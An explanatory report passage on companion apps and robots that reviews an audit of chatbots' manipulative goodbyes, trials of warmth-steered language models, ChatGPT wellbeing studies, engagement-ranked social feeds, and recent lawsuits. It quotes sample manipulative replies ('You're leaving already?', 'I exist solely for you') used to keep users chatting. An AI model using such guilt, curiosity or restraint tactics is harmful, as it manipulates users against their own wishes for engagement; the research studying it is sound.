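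De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They opened a new account or conversation, exchanged four rounds of messages, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two people sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost perfectly.

The chatbots used six manipulative tactics when users said goodbye. The most common, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to protest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot acted hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few replies carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing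 app, used none.

Published figures for the overall share range from about 37% to 43%. The most recent summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives "over one-third", which fits the lower figure, but does not explain the revision. The 37% is an average for the five apps that used the tactics. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

The audit cannot show whether developers wrote these replies, training on engagement produced them, or the models borrowed them from fiction, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, they talked to popular characters that the app displayed, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may be possessive because that is his role. Flourish produced no such replies in the audit, which shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way.

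Four exchanges with a stranger also gave the apps little chance to identify a lonely user, so the audit recorded how they treat everyone by default. This corresponds to the robot in the invented goodbye example that can't read moods and shows all its owners the same sad face. An app that saves its strongest appeals for people who seem lonely would have looked harmless in this audit.

### Whether the replies keep people talking

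De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect of these replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then chose one of three farewells to send. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, which used a slightly less warm neutral goodbye, other people read a single such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

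| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

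All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the neutral goodbye. The widely reported increase of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after the promise of "one more thing", compared with the neutral goodbye. The figure is correct but sounds more dramatic than it is, because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral goodbye. People stayed 82 seconds longer, which is still a lot for one sentence that an app could use every day.

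The reply "I exist solely for you", the one most like a sad face at the door, was the least effective, holding people for an extra 26 seconds (effect size 0.38). De Freitas and colleagues also asked people how they had felt when they read the reply, to see which feelings could explain the extra activity. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of it. Curiosity explained some of the effect of "one more thing", but only about six or seven of the extra seconds in a repeat of the experiment. Anger was linked to more messages but not to more time, probably because people wrote a short protest and left.

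People may have to know a companion for longer than 15 minutes before it can make them feel guilty, so this is weak evidence about a companion that someone has lived with for a year. But people seem to be polite even to a companion they have just met. Among those who wrote back after the companion acted hurt, 54% answered politely, and one kept reassuring it after making clear that they were leaving. Across all five tactics, three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

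The experiment was partly artificial, because people said goodbye when an on-screen message told them their required time was up, and the researchers were paying them. Someone who has to catch a bus would be harder to delay. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, researchers tested only the "one more thing" reply, which worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. De Freitas's conclusion that nobody should feel immune goes too far, because an average can rise a great deal even when many people leave at once.

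### Which tactics people see through

The 1,137 people who read a single exchange also rated how manipulative the reply was. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so the tactics were noticeable to people who were asked about manipulation directly. Real users probably notice less, because no one asks them about it during a chat.

Whether people recognised a tactic did not determine whether they objected to it. When the companion acted hurt or described grabbing the user, people said they would be more likely to stop using the app and warn others about it, and more willing to see the company sued. "One more thing", the tactic that kept people longest, did not differ from the neutral goodbye on any of these measures. "You're leaving already?" raised only how strongly people felt the company should be liable, from 58 to 66 points.

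This complicates the idea of hidden influence, because users can see the sentence about "one more thing" but its purpose is hidden. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, newer analysis found that people who perceived a manipulative intent were less likely to stay out of curiosity. That finding supports Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, since the tactic loses some of its power when people see its purpose. It also gives some reason to expect that a notice about a robot's training would help its owner, although reading about a motive in a manual is different from noticing it yourself months later, when it matters.

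De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that apps should seriously consider whether to keep using these tactics, or at least consider using only some of them. A company that chose to use only some would drop the threats and neediness and keep the appeals to curiosity. Training could produce the same result without anyone choosing it. A reward that rose with minutes of use and fell with cancellations would favour replies that delay people's exit without annoying them. Public outrage about clingy chatbots may therefore make the remaining manipulation harder to notice.

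Other audits have looked at the apps' screens and prices as well as their conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) counted 87 cases across several companion apps in which misleading, missing or delayed information worked against the user, and 100 in which the design of a choice did so. Linky, for example, placed its daily rewards on the subscription screen so that users would see the offers whenever they collected one. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that platforms are finding ways to charge for the interaction itself, for instance by limiting how much dialogue a user gets. Charging for more conversation gives a company a financial reason to delay a user's goodbye. The paper calls tactics that exploit the user's bond with a character "relationship-based" deceptive patterns.

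### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether using a chatbot changes how people feel. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

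The engaging voice sounded happier and responded with more emotion, so it was the closest in the trial to a companion robot's manner. People used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After accounting for time spent, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people with text. These advantages faded at high levels of use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable users of text.

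Text conversations were also more emotional. People disclosed more about themselves when they typed, perhaps because nobody nearby could overhear them. The most humanlike version doesn't always have the strongest effect, which matters to designers who want to create attachment and to regulators who want to prevent it.

The most quoted result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than people who had started at the same level but used it less. Fang and colleagues assigned the voices and topics at random, but people chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore used ChatGPT more. The trial can't separate this from harm done by the chatbot.

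The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising with real people both fell slightly over the month across all the groups, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Dependence started low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most participants had never used a companion app.

In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people who felt that the chatbot shared their emotions and was affected by them were more dependent on it. They measured both at the end of the trial, so dependence could have led people to see shared feelings as easily as the reverse. To test whether displayed emotion increases dependence, a trial would have to vary how much emotion a chatbot displays towards the user. Kirk and colleagues did something close to that.

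### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a technique related to the one that drives the face in Emo-H2A. They found a direction v inside a language model for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. Instead of reading the model's hidden state h along this direction, as Emo-H2A does, they pushed it that way:

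h′ = h + λv

With λ at +1 the model behaves like an effusive friend, at 0 it is unchanged, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers could therefore set the model's level of warmth in advance, and users could not easily change it through conversation.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants chatted with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed British politics. The model remembered earlier conversations with only some participants. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

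At first, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models a little and had come to like the cold ones more. They never rated the warm models as more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and users of the warm models scored 6 points higher on average. This sadness grew over the month, especially in the final week, when people were about to lose access, while their feeling of being understood declined. Users of the warm models also ended the month about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

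At the end, people could take extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Those who did had also reported much more sadness about parting, so the choice seems to reflect real feeling. But people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The evidence that warmth creates attachment therefore comes mostly from self-reports.

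The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. This is good evidence that a month of warmth made no meaningful difference to the average person's wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, which is too small to matter much for any individual.

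Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23% of people, sadness about parting rose while enjoyment of the chats fell, a combination they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate was one more in every 11 when they compared warm models used for emotional conversations with cold ones used for politics. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers and falls far short of clinical addiction. The first estimate only just passed a lenient, one-sided statistical test, though the evidence for the second was stronger.

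Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, and the most effusive model put people off. The median model released in 2025 behaved roughly like λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak. First impressions were misleading, so a company that trains its model on ratings of single conversations, as Kirk and colleagues say is typical, will select for warmth that people enjoy less after a month but find harder to give up.

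### Whether the apps relieve loneliness

The best defence of companion apps is that lonely people feel better when they use them. De Freitas, who also researched farewells, takes this seriously and co-wrote *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2025 paper in the Journal of Consumer Research. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt about 2.5 points more positive straight after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one. That benefit shrank from session to session, but someone who is miserable on a particular evening may still welcome it.

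Longer trials have mostly failed to find lasting relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas describes a trial in which 183 people chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. It also didn't seem especially addictive, since the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks later. This is evidence against claims that companions are addictive, although 183 people are too few to reveal much about a small vulnerable group.

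Two other papers from 2026 are less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. The causation could also run the other way, with people who are already withdrawing from others taking up an AI companion.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) avoids that problem with an experiment. In it, 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day were paid to give up AI for either two weeks or a single day. Those who stayed away longer became less lonely and interacted more with other people. Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Perhaps some of the human contact that ChatGPT had replaced was as ordinary as asking a colleague for help.

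These participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better for it. They also agreed to do so for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. Still, the experiment provides the comparison that Fang and colleagues lacked, and its results suggest displacement even when users aren't seeking companionship.

The trials provide much stronger evidence for brief comfort than for lasting relief. But they mostly recruited ordinary adults, who are less lonely, and so have less room to improve, than someone who is housebound and goes days without a visitor. An app might help that person more, but the added benefit would barely show up in a trial of the general population. None of the relief depends on manipulative farewells. An app can comfort someone for half an hour and then let them leave without manipulation, and Flourish used no manipulative farewells in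 any of its 200 tests.

### From the app to the robot

The language model is the part of a companion app that transfers most directly to a robot. A model that writes "You're leaving already?" on a phone can write the same line for a robot, and software such as Emo-H2A would give the robot a matching facial expression. The results on warmth probably apply to robots too, since people were responding to what the model wrote. They suggest that a robot maker who wanted to maximize users' attachment would choose a moderately affectionate character over an adoring one.

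Companion robots can have the same kind of memory as apps, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on how attached people became, even though they clearly noticed when the model remembered them. They even found warm models without memory more personal than cold ones. A month of short chats may be too little for shared history to build up, whereas UBTECH intends the U1's memory to last for the life of the product. A manipulative system could also use memory to record which appeals had worked on its owner.

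Robot makers share only part of the app companies' incentive to prolong conversations. An app typically earns more when people talk more or subscribe for longer, but the maker of a robot that costs 119,800 yuan has most of its money before the first conversation. If it never charges again, it gains little by keeping users from ending a conversation. Subscriptions, paid upgrades or contracts that reward heavy use of the kind reported for ElliQ would restore the incentive. A buyer can therefore learn something about the risk by asking how the company earns money after the sale.

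Someone who finds an app clingy can delete it and install a rival in a minute, and De Freitas and colleagues found that the crudest tactics made people want to do that. The owner of an expensive robot has more reason to put up with clingy behavior, so the threat of losing customers, which restrains app makers a little, would restrain robot makers less.

Touch and presence are harder to judge because the app studies include neither. On a phone, the line about grabbing the user's arm is only text, and some people laughed at it, but a robot with working arms could actually do it. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* explains the argument in De Freitas's paper on attachment that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users can feel responsible for them. Presence may strengthen that sense of obligation, because a robot stays in view at home while a closed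 app does not.

Companion apps and robots differ most in how users can leave them. An app can usually detect that someone is leaving only if they say so, and most users just close it. A robot with a camera could detect its owner picking up a coat, and could respond to every departure before the owner speaks. But once the owner walks out of the front door, they are out of the robot's reach, whereas an app can still send a notification to their phone.

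The apps' replies also left a written record, whereas a robot's brief sad look as its owner reaches for the door leaves nothing to quote. Two people could read "I exist solely for you" and agree on what kind of message it was. One participant in the experiments posted a screenshot of the companion's farewell on Reddit, where several people described such farewells as clingy or possessive.

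## Social media feeds ranked for engagement, and how far the parallel holds

By 2012, Facebook was ranking posts with an algorithm meant to show people what they would find most relevant and engaging. Such a feed is an obvious comparison for a companion robot tuned to keep its owner in the room, and researchers have tested feeds on far more people than have ever met such a robot. A basic difference is that other people write the posts in a feed, and the software only decides which ones a user sees first.

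### How a feed scores a post

The software predicts how likely a particular user is to respond to each post in several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. With three kinds of response, the score of a post is

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

where the company chooses the weights. As an invented example, suppose a click counts for 1, a reply for 10 and a share for 3. One of the user's friends has posted photographs of her garden, and a commentator has insulted the party that the user votes for.

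| Post | P(click) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photographs | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.33 |
| Insult | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.59 |

The feed ranks the insult first, although the user is twice as likely to click on the garden and would say they preferred it if asked. The user ignores most insults but replies to about one in 25, and the ranking gives replies a large weight. If every weight were 1, the garden would rank first, with a score of 0.22 to the insult's 0.17. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting angry users, as long as someone decides that replies are valuable.

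Adding what users say they want to the score can reverse the order. Suppose the user has a 70% chance of saying yes to more posts like the garden and a 20% chance of saying yes to more like the insult, and this probability has a weight of 1. The garden then scores 1.03 and the insult 0.79. But *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that platforms seldom have such answers. They therefore still rank mainly by engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including replies, retweets and whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes. A reward for lingering is the closest equivalent in a feed to rewarding a robot for the minutes its owner stays.

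### Facebook's experiment on mood

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. In one experiment Facebook hid some of the positive posts by users' friends, and in the other it hid some of the negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

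Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in people's own status updates. Per ten thousand words, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive words. No effect size was larger than 0.02, a tenth of what researchers usually call small. The paper lists the smallest as 0.001, but this is probably an error for 0.01, because only the other three effect sizes follow from the published test statistics.

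The paper also claims that emotions spread to people "without their awareness", which goes further than the experiment supports. Nobody asked users how they felt or whether they had noticed anything. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact, without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying their friends, because hiding negative posts also led to more positive words, but tact could explain that result too.

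In the same experiment, people wrote 3.3% fewer words when the feed hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A company that wants its users to post therefore has a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, especially positive ones. Rewarding engagement does not always favour anger, and a robot trained to maximise the time its owner spends with it might equally learn to act cheerful if that kept the owner interacting.

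Most of the controversy was about consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project did not fall under its programme, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal then published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which editor-in-chief Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its methods may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. A robot maker that tested two goodbye faces on its customers would be running the same kind of experiment, and could point to the same kind of consent in its terms of sale.

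### What an engagement ranking picks

Facebook's test hid posts by a rule the researchers chose, so it does not show which posts an ordinary ranking favours. Milli and colleagues studied this on Twitter in February 2023. Their 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. Milli's team also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

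The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). Among political tweets, the differences were larger, at 0.75 for anger expressed and 0.37 for anger felt. Overall, the ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected people to feel happier and less angry because they reasonably assumed that a platform would want its users to enjoy themselves and come back. People also thought worse of their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

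Participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06), but they valued the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. At least for politics, then, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. On most subjects, the ranking did no worse than showing recent tweets, and perhaps a little better.

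Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So asking people what they want has drawbacks too, and a lonely owner who could choose a robot's behaviour might ask for one that never disagrees.

Participants rated tweets one by one on a survey page instead of scrolling through them as people normally do on Twitter. They were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. The audit is good evidence about which tweets the ranking selected, but weaker evidence about how people felt after normal scrolling.

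### Reordering the feed while people read

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied feeds under conditions closer to normal reading. Hancock, who had worked on the Facebook test, was a co-author, but this time the participants consented beforehand. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed an extension that could intercept and reorder their feed within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

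After three days without changes, the extension reordered people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, which increased exposure by 23%. The feeds also included short surveys about how people felt at that moment.

When people saw fewer hostile posts, their anger fell by 5.1 points on a 100-point scale and their sadness by 3.7. When they saw more, anger rose by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Calm and excitement did not change. In a survey after the experiment, warmth towards the other party, measured from 0 to 100 degrees, rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 with more. Those warmth estimates are imprecise, and the true changes could be close to zero or about twice as large.

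The survey at the end showed no significant change in anger or sadness, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that the emotional effects were short-lived. But in that survey, people reported which emotions they associated with reading social media over the previous week. Since they had reported different levels of anger during that week, they may not have remembered how they felt. If so, asking users about their feelings a few days later will miss changes that happened.

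Most participants (74.2%) said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This is some of the best evidence from any feed that software can shift people's feelings without their knowing how. The percentage is inflated, however, because it includes the control groups, whose posts stayed in their original order. Participants also noticed their anger, since they reported it, but didn't know that the extension had contributed to it.

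The reordering made no significant difference to how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which the ranking selected angrier political tweets and more emotional tweets in general. The two studies defined hostility differently, and platforms change their rankings often, so both results may be correct for the feeds examined. A platform could probably show people less hostility without losing much business, so showing them more is harder to excuse.

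### Leaving the platform, or leaving the ranking

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election. They compared people who deactivated their account for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week group scored 0.060 standard deviations better for Facebook and 0.041 better for Instagram.

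These benefits were small, and they came in the last weeks of an election campaign, when a break from Facebook may have been unusually welcome. They cannot be attributed to the ranking, because people who deactivated their accounts also gave up their friends' news, the advertisements and the habit of checking their phone. Exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook result and women under 25 for the Instagram one. Subgroup results like these often fail to replicate, but they fit the suspicion that a small average can hide a larger effect on some people.

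Other researchers changed the ranking and left people on the platform. During the same election campaign, Guess and co-authors gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Milli and colleagues, this had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. Piccardi and colleagues report that it did not detectably change political attitudes either. A related study by Guess and co-authors looked at reshared posts and found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

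### Why some experiments find an effect and others do not

The size of the effect depends partly on when the researchers measured it. The largest effects appear when people rate a tweet they have just read or answer a question in the middle of their feed. Weeks later, the differences are tiny or too small to detect. The trials of companion apps had a similar pattern. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models lifted people's mood slightly after a chat but made no difference to their emotional health after a month.

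The size and aim of the change also matter. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to affect how people see their opponents. Switching to chronological order moves every kind of post at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For example, a depressing news story could replace an insult at the top of someone's feed.

None of these experiments tests the effects of ranking everybody's feed for years. Milli and colleagues note that ranking also influences what people write, because they learn which posts attract attention. A person who switches to chronological order still reads posts by people who have learned to write for the ranked feed. The experiments with chronological feeds may therefore understate ranking's effect on a platform as a whole.

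It seems fair to conclude that changing a feed can make people somewhat angrier or calmer while they read, that they mostly can't tell why, and that lasting effects on the average person's mood are small. The small lasting effects are less reassuring about robots than they seem. If a robot has learned to delay its owner at the door by making them feel guilty, the guilt only has to last as long as the goodbye. A survey taken a month later would not detect it, even though it had made the owner late for a film.

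### What courts and regulators have found

Juries and regulators have recently considered whether social media companies designed their products to be addictive. Their conclusions are narrower than the headlines. Many of the largest sums come from settlements, which do not establish that the claims were true.

Two American juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman, as The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) summarises as a finding that the companies had harmed her health by designing their services to be addictive. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that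 found it to blame* (2026). In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had put profit ahead of users' safety and harmed children's mental health, and set a penalty of $375 million, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. The $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October was for misleading users about privacy and hate speech, not for addictive design.

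A second trial in Los Angeles was meant to test the claims of two teenagers who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with both of them. Snap, the last defendant, also settled with them in November, during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports, so no jury decided whether the features had harmed the teenagers.

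Meta also settled with nearly every US state in August and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The Korea Times puts the settlement's value at up to $18 billion, while Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, give $17.1 billion. Florida rejected the deal as too small, and some states are still suing Meta's competitors. Morris cites a Bloomberg estimate of about 9,800 pending personal injury cases. Curley (2026), in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. A federal case brought by other districts is continuing, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health*. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

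The European Commission's findings on addictive design are so far only preliminary. It is applying the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. According to Stanciuc (*EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026), it wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll and could fine the company up to $12 billion.

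The Commission's most relevant allegation for companion robots came in November and concerns TikTok's "For You" feed. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's reasoning is that someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more of them, and pressing "not interested" may not help much because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit preferences. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on those preferences. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It can still respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm them.

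If the Commission confirms them, the principle would apply easily to a robot whose owner has said they want to go out three evenings a week. The American verdicts are harder to apply. The Los Angeles jury found that two companies had been negligent towards one young woman, but neither that jury nor anyone in the European cases decided that a ranking had covertly changed anyone's feelings.

### Where a robot works like a feed

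Social media feeds and companion robots are most alike in what they can be trained to maximize. A company can train a feed to increase clicks and viewing time, and could train a robot's face to increase the time people spend in the same room as it. In both cases, what people do may differ from what they would say they want. However, outsiders know roughly what Twitter's ranking predicted in 2023, whereas UBTECH has not said what the training of its UWORLD U1 rewarded. The parallel is therefore a reason to ask robot makers about their objectives, not evidence that they have copied those of the feeds.

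Robots and feeds both personalise, but from different information. A feed can record that someone spent two minutes on a post, but not whether they were laughing, crying or away from the screen. A robot with a camera can use the person's facial expressions, which makes it better at finding the appeals that work on a particular owner, as in the invented goodbye example. The same information could also protect the owner. TikTok's software cannot see a teenager look sadder as the videos get bleaker, but a robot maker could program its product to change the subject when the owner looked worse from one evening to the next.

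Both can also form a feedback loop, in which the user responds, the software updates its predictions, and the next post or expression fits those predictions more closely. A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, while a robot's language model composes each sentence for the person listening. If the U1 is as quick as UBTECH says, it could also try an expression in the middle of a conversation and observe the reaction almost at once.

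The two cases also differ in where the emotion comes from. A friend who writes an angry post is usually angry, and catching some of that anger may be a sensible response to what happened to them. If a feed manipulates its users, it does so by choosing whose feelings they see. An owner learns nothing about anyone's feelings from a robot's sadness at the door, unless the robot has feelings of its own. On Noggle's account, manipulation produces emotions that do not fit the situation, which makes the robot the clearer case of manipulation.

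### What outsiders can see

Users of a feed see each post they are shown but not the posts the ranking left out, just as owners of a robot see each expression it makes but not the ones it could have made instead. But researchers have had a baseline for ranked feeds. Twitter let users turn the ranking off, so Milli and colleagues could compare the ranked tweets with the most recent ones. A robot's expressions have no comparable baseline. A motionless face is itself an expression, and most owners would find it stranger than a sad one. Anyone who claims that a robot looks too sad when someone leaves must therefore first decide how sad it should look.

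Outsiders also have much less access to a robot's data. Milli and Piccardi could study a platform's ranking without its permission because a feed arrives in the user's browser, where an extension can copy or reorder it. A robot's instructions come from inside a sealed machine or from the maker's servers, so an owner can film its face but cannot install an extension that replaces sad expressions with neutral ones to test the effect.

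Researchers' access to feed data is imperfect. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission adopted preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to its public data. But much of what a platform holds is meant for other people to read, whereas almost everything a companion robot records is private, including visitors' faces. Researchers could not request it as public data. The researchers in the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo did not analyse its conversations, to protect privacy.

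Privacy also makes the influence harder for other people to notice. If a platform shows thousands of people the same provocative post, some of them will complain, and a journalist can look it up. When a robot looks hurt as its owner leaves for choir practice, usually only the owner sees it.

### A few thousand owners instead of billions of posts

A companion robot looks safer than a feed in its business model and scale, at least for now. Most social media is free and earns money from advertisements, so the company benefits from every extra minute of use, while a robot maker collects most of its money at the sale. No maker is yet known to sell advertising through a companion robot. A maker that did would have the same reason as a feed company to lengthen conversations, and a new reason to learn when the robot's owner is easiest to persuade.

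The small number of robots also limits the total harm they could do. Kramer and colleagues defended their tiny effects by pointing out that even an effect of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013. With so few U1s due for delivery this year, even a strong effect on every owner would not show up in national statistics. If their critics are right, feeds can also change a whole country's politics or the way people write, which a few thousand robots in separate homes cannot do. None of this limits the harm to an individual owner, who may spend every evening with the robot.

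A maker with a small fleet has less data to learn from than Facebook, but it could still detect small effects. With about 155,000 people in each group, Facebook could reliably detect an effect of around 0.01 standard deviations. Suppose a maker has 1,500 robots that each have one goodbye a day and choose at random between two expressions. After a month it would have data on 45,000 goodbyes, enough to detect an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations on how long owners stay. This calculation is simplified, but it suggests that a company could find quite subtle ways to delay people without an audience as large as Facebook's.

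Independent researchers would be much worse off. If they recruited 200 owners, changed how the robot said goodbye for half of them, and compared the two groups once, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Observing each owner many times would let them detect smaller effects, but they would need the maker's cooperation to vary the robot's expressions at all.

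## What would have to be visible to detect emotional manipulation

People who call for transparent companion robots may want users to know that the robot is a machine, to see what it has inferred about them, or to know what its maker trained it to achieve. Or they may want outsiders to be able to test what it does. Each of these four kinds of transparency would expose some forms of manipulation but not others.

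| What people can see | What this would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is a machine | A false belief that the robot feels sad | The purpose of the sad face |
| What the robot has inferred about its user | That it classes the user as lonely, which makes targeting possible | A sad face shown to everyone, and what the robot does with the inference |
| What the maker optimises | A reward for minutes of use, even before it has changed any expression | A hand-written rule, farewells borrowed from novels, and unexpected side effects of training |
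| How the robot behaves in outside tests | Any pattern the tests cover, whatever caused it | Behaviour that depends on a long shared history or starts after a software update |

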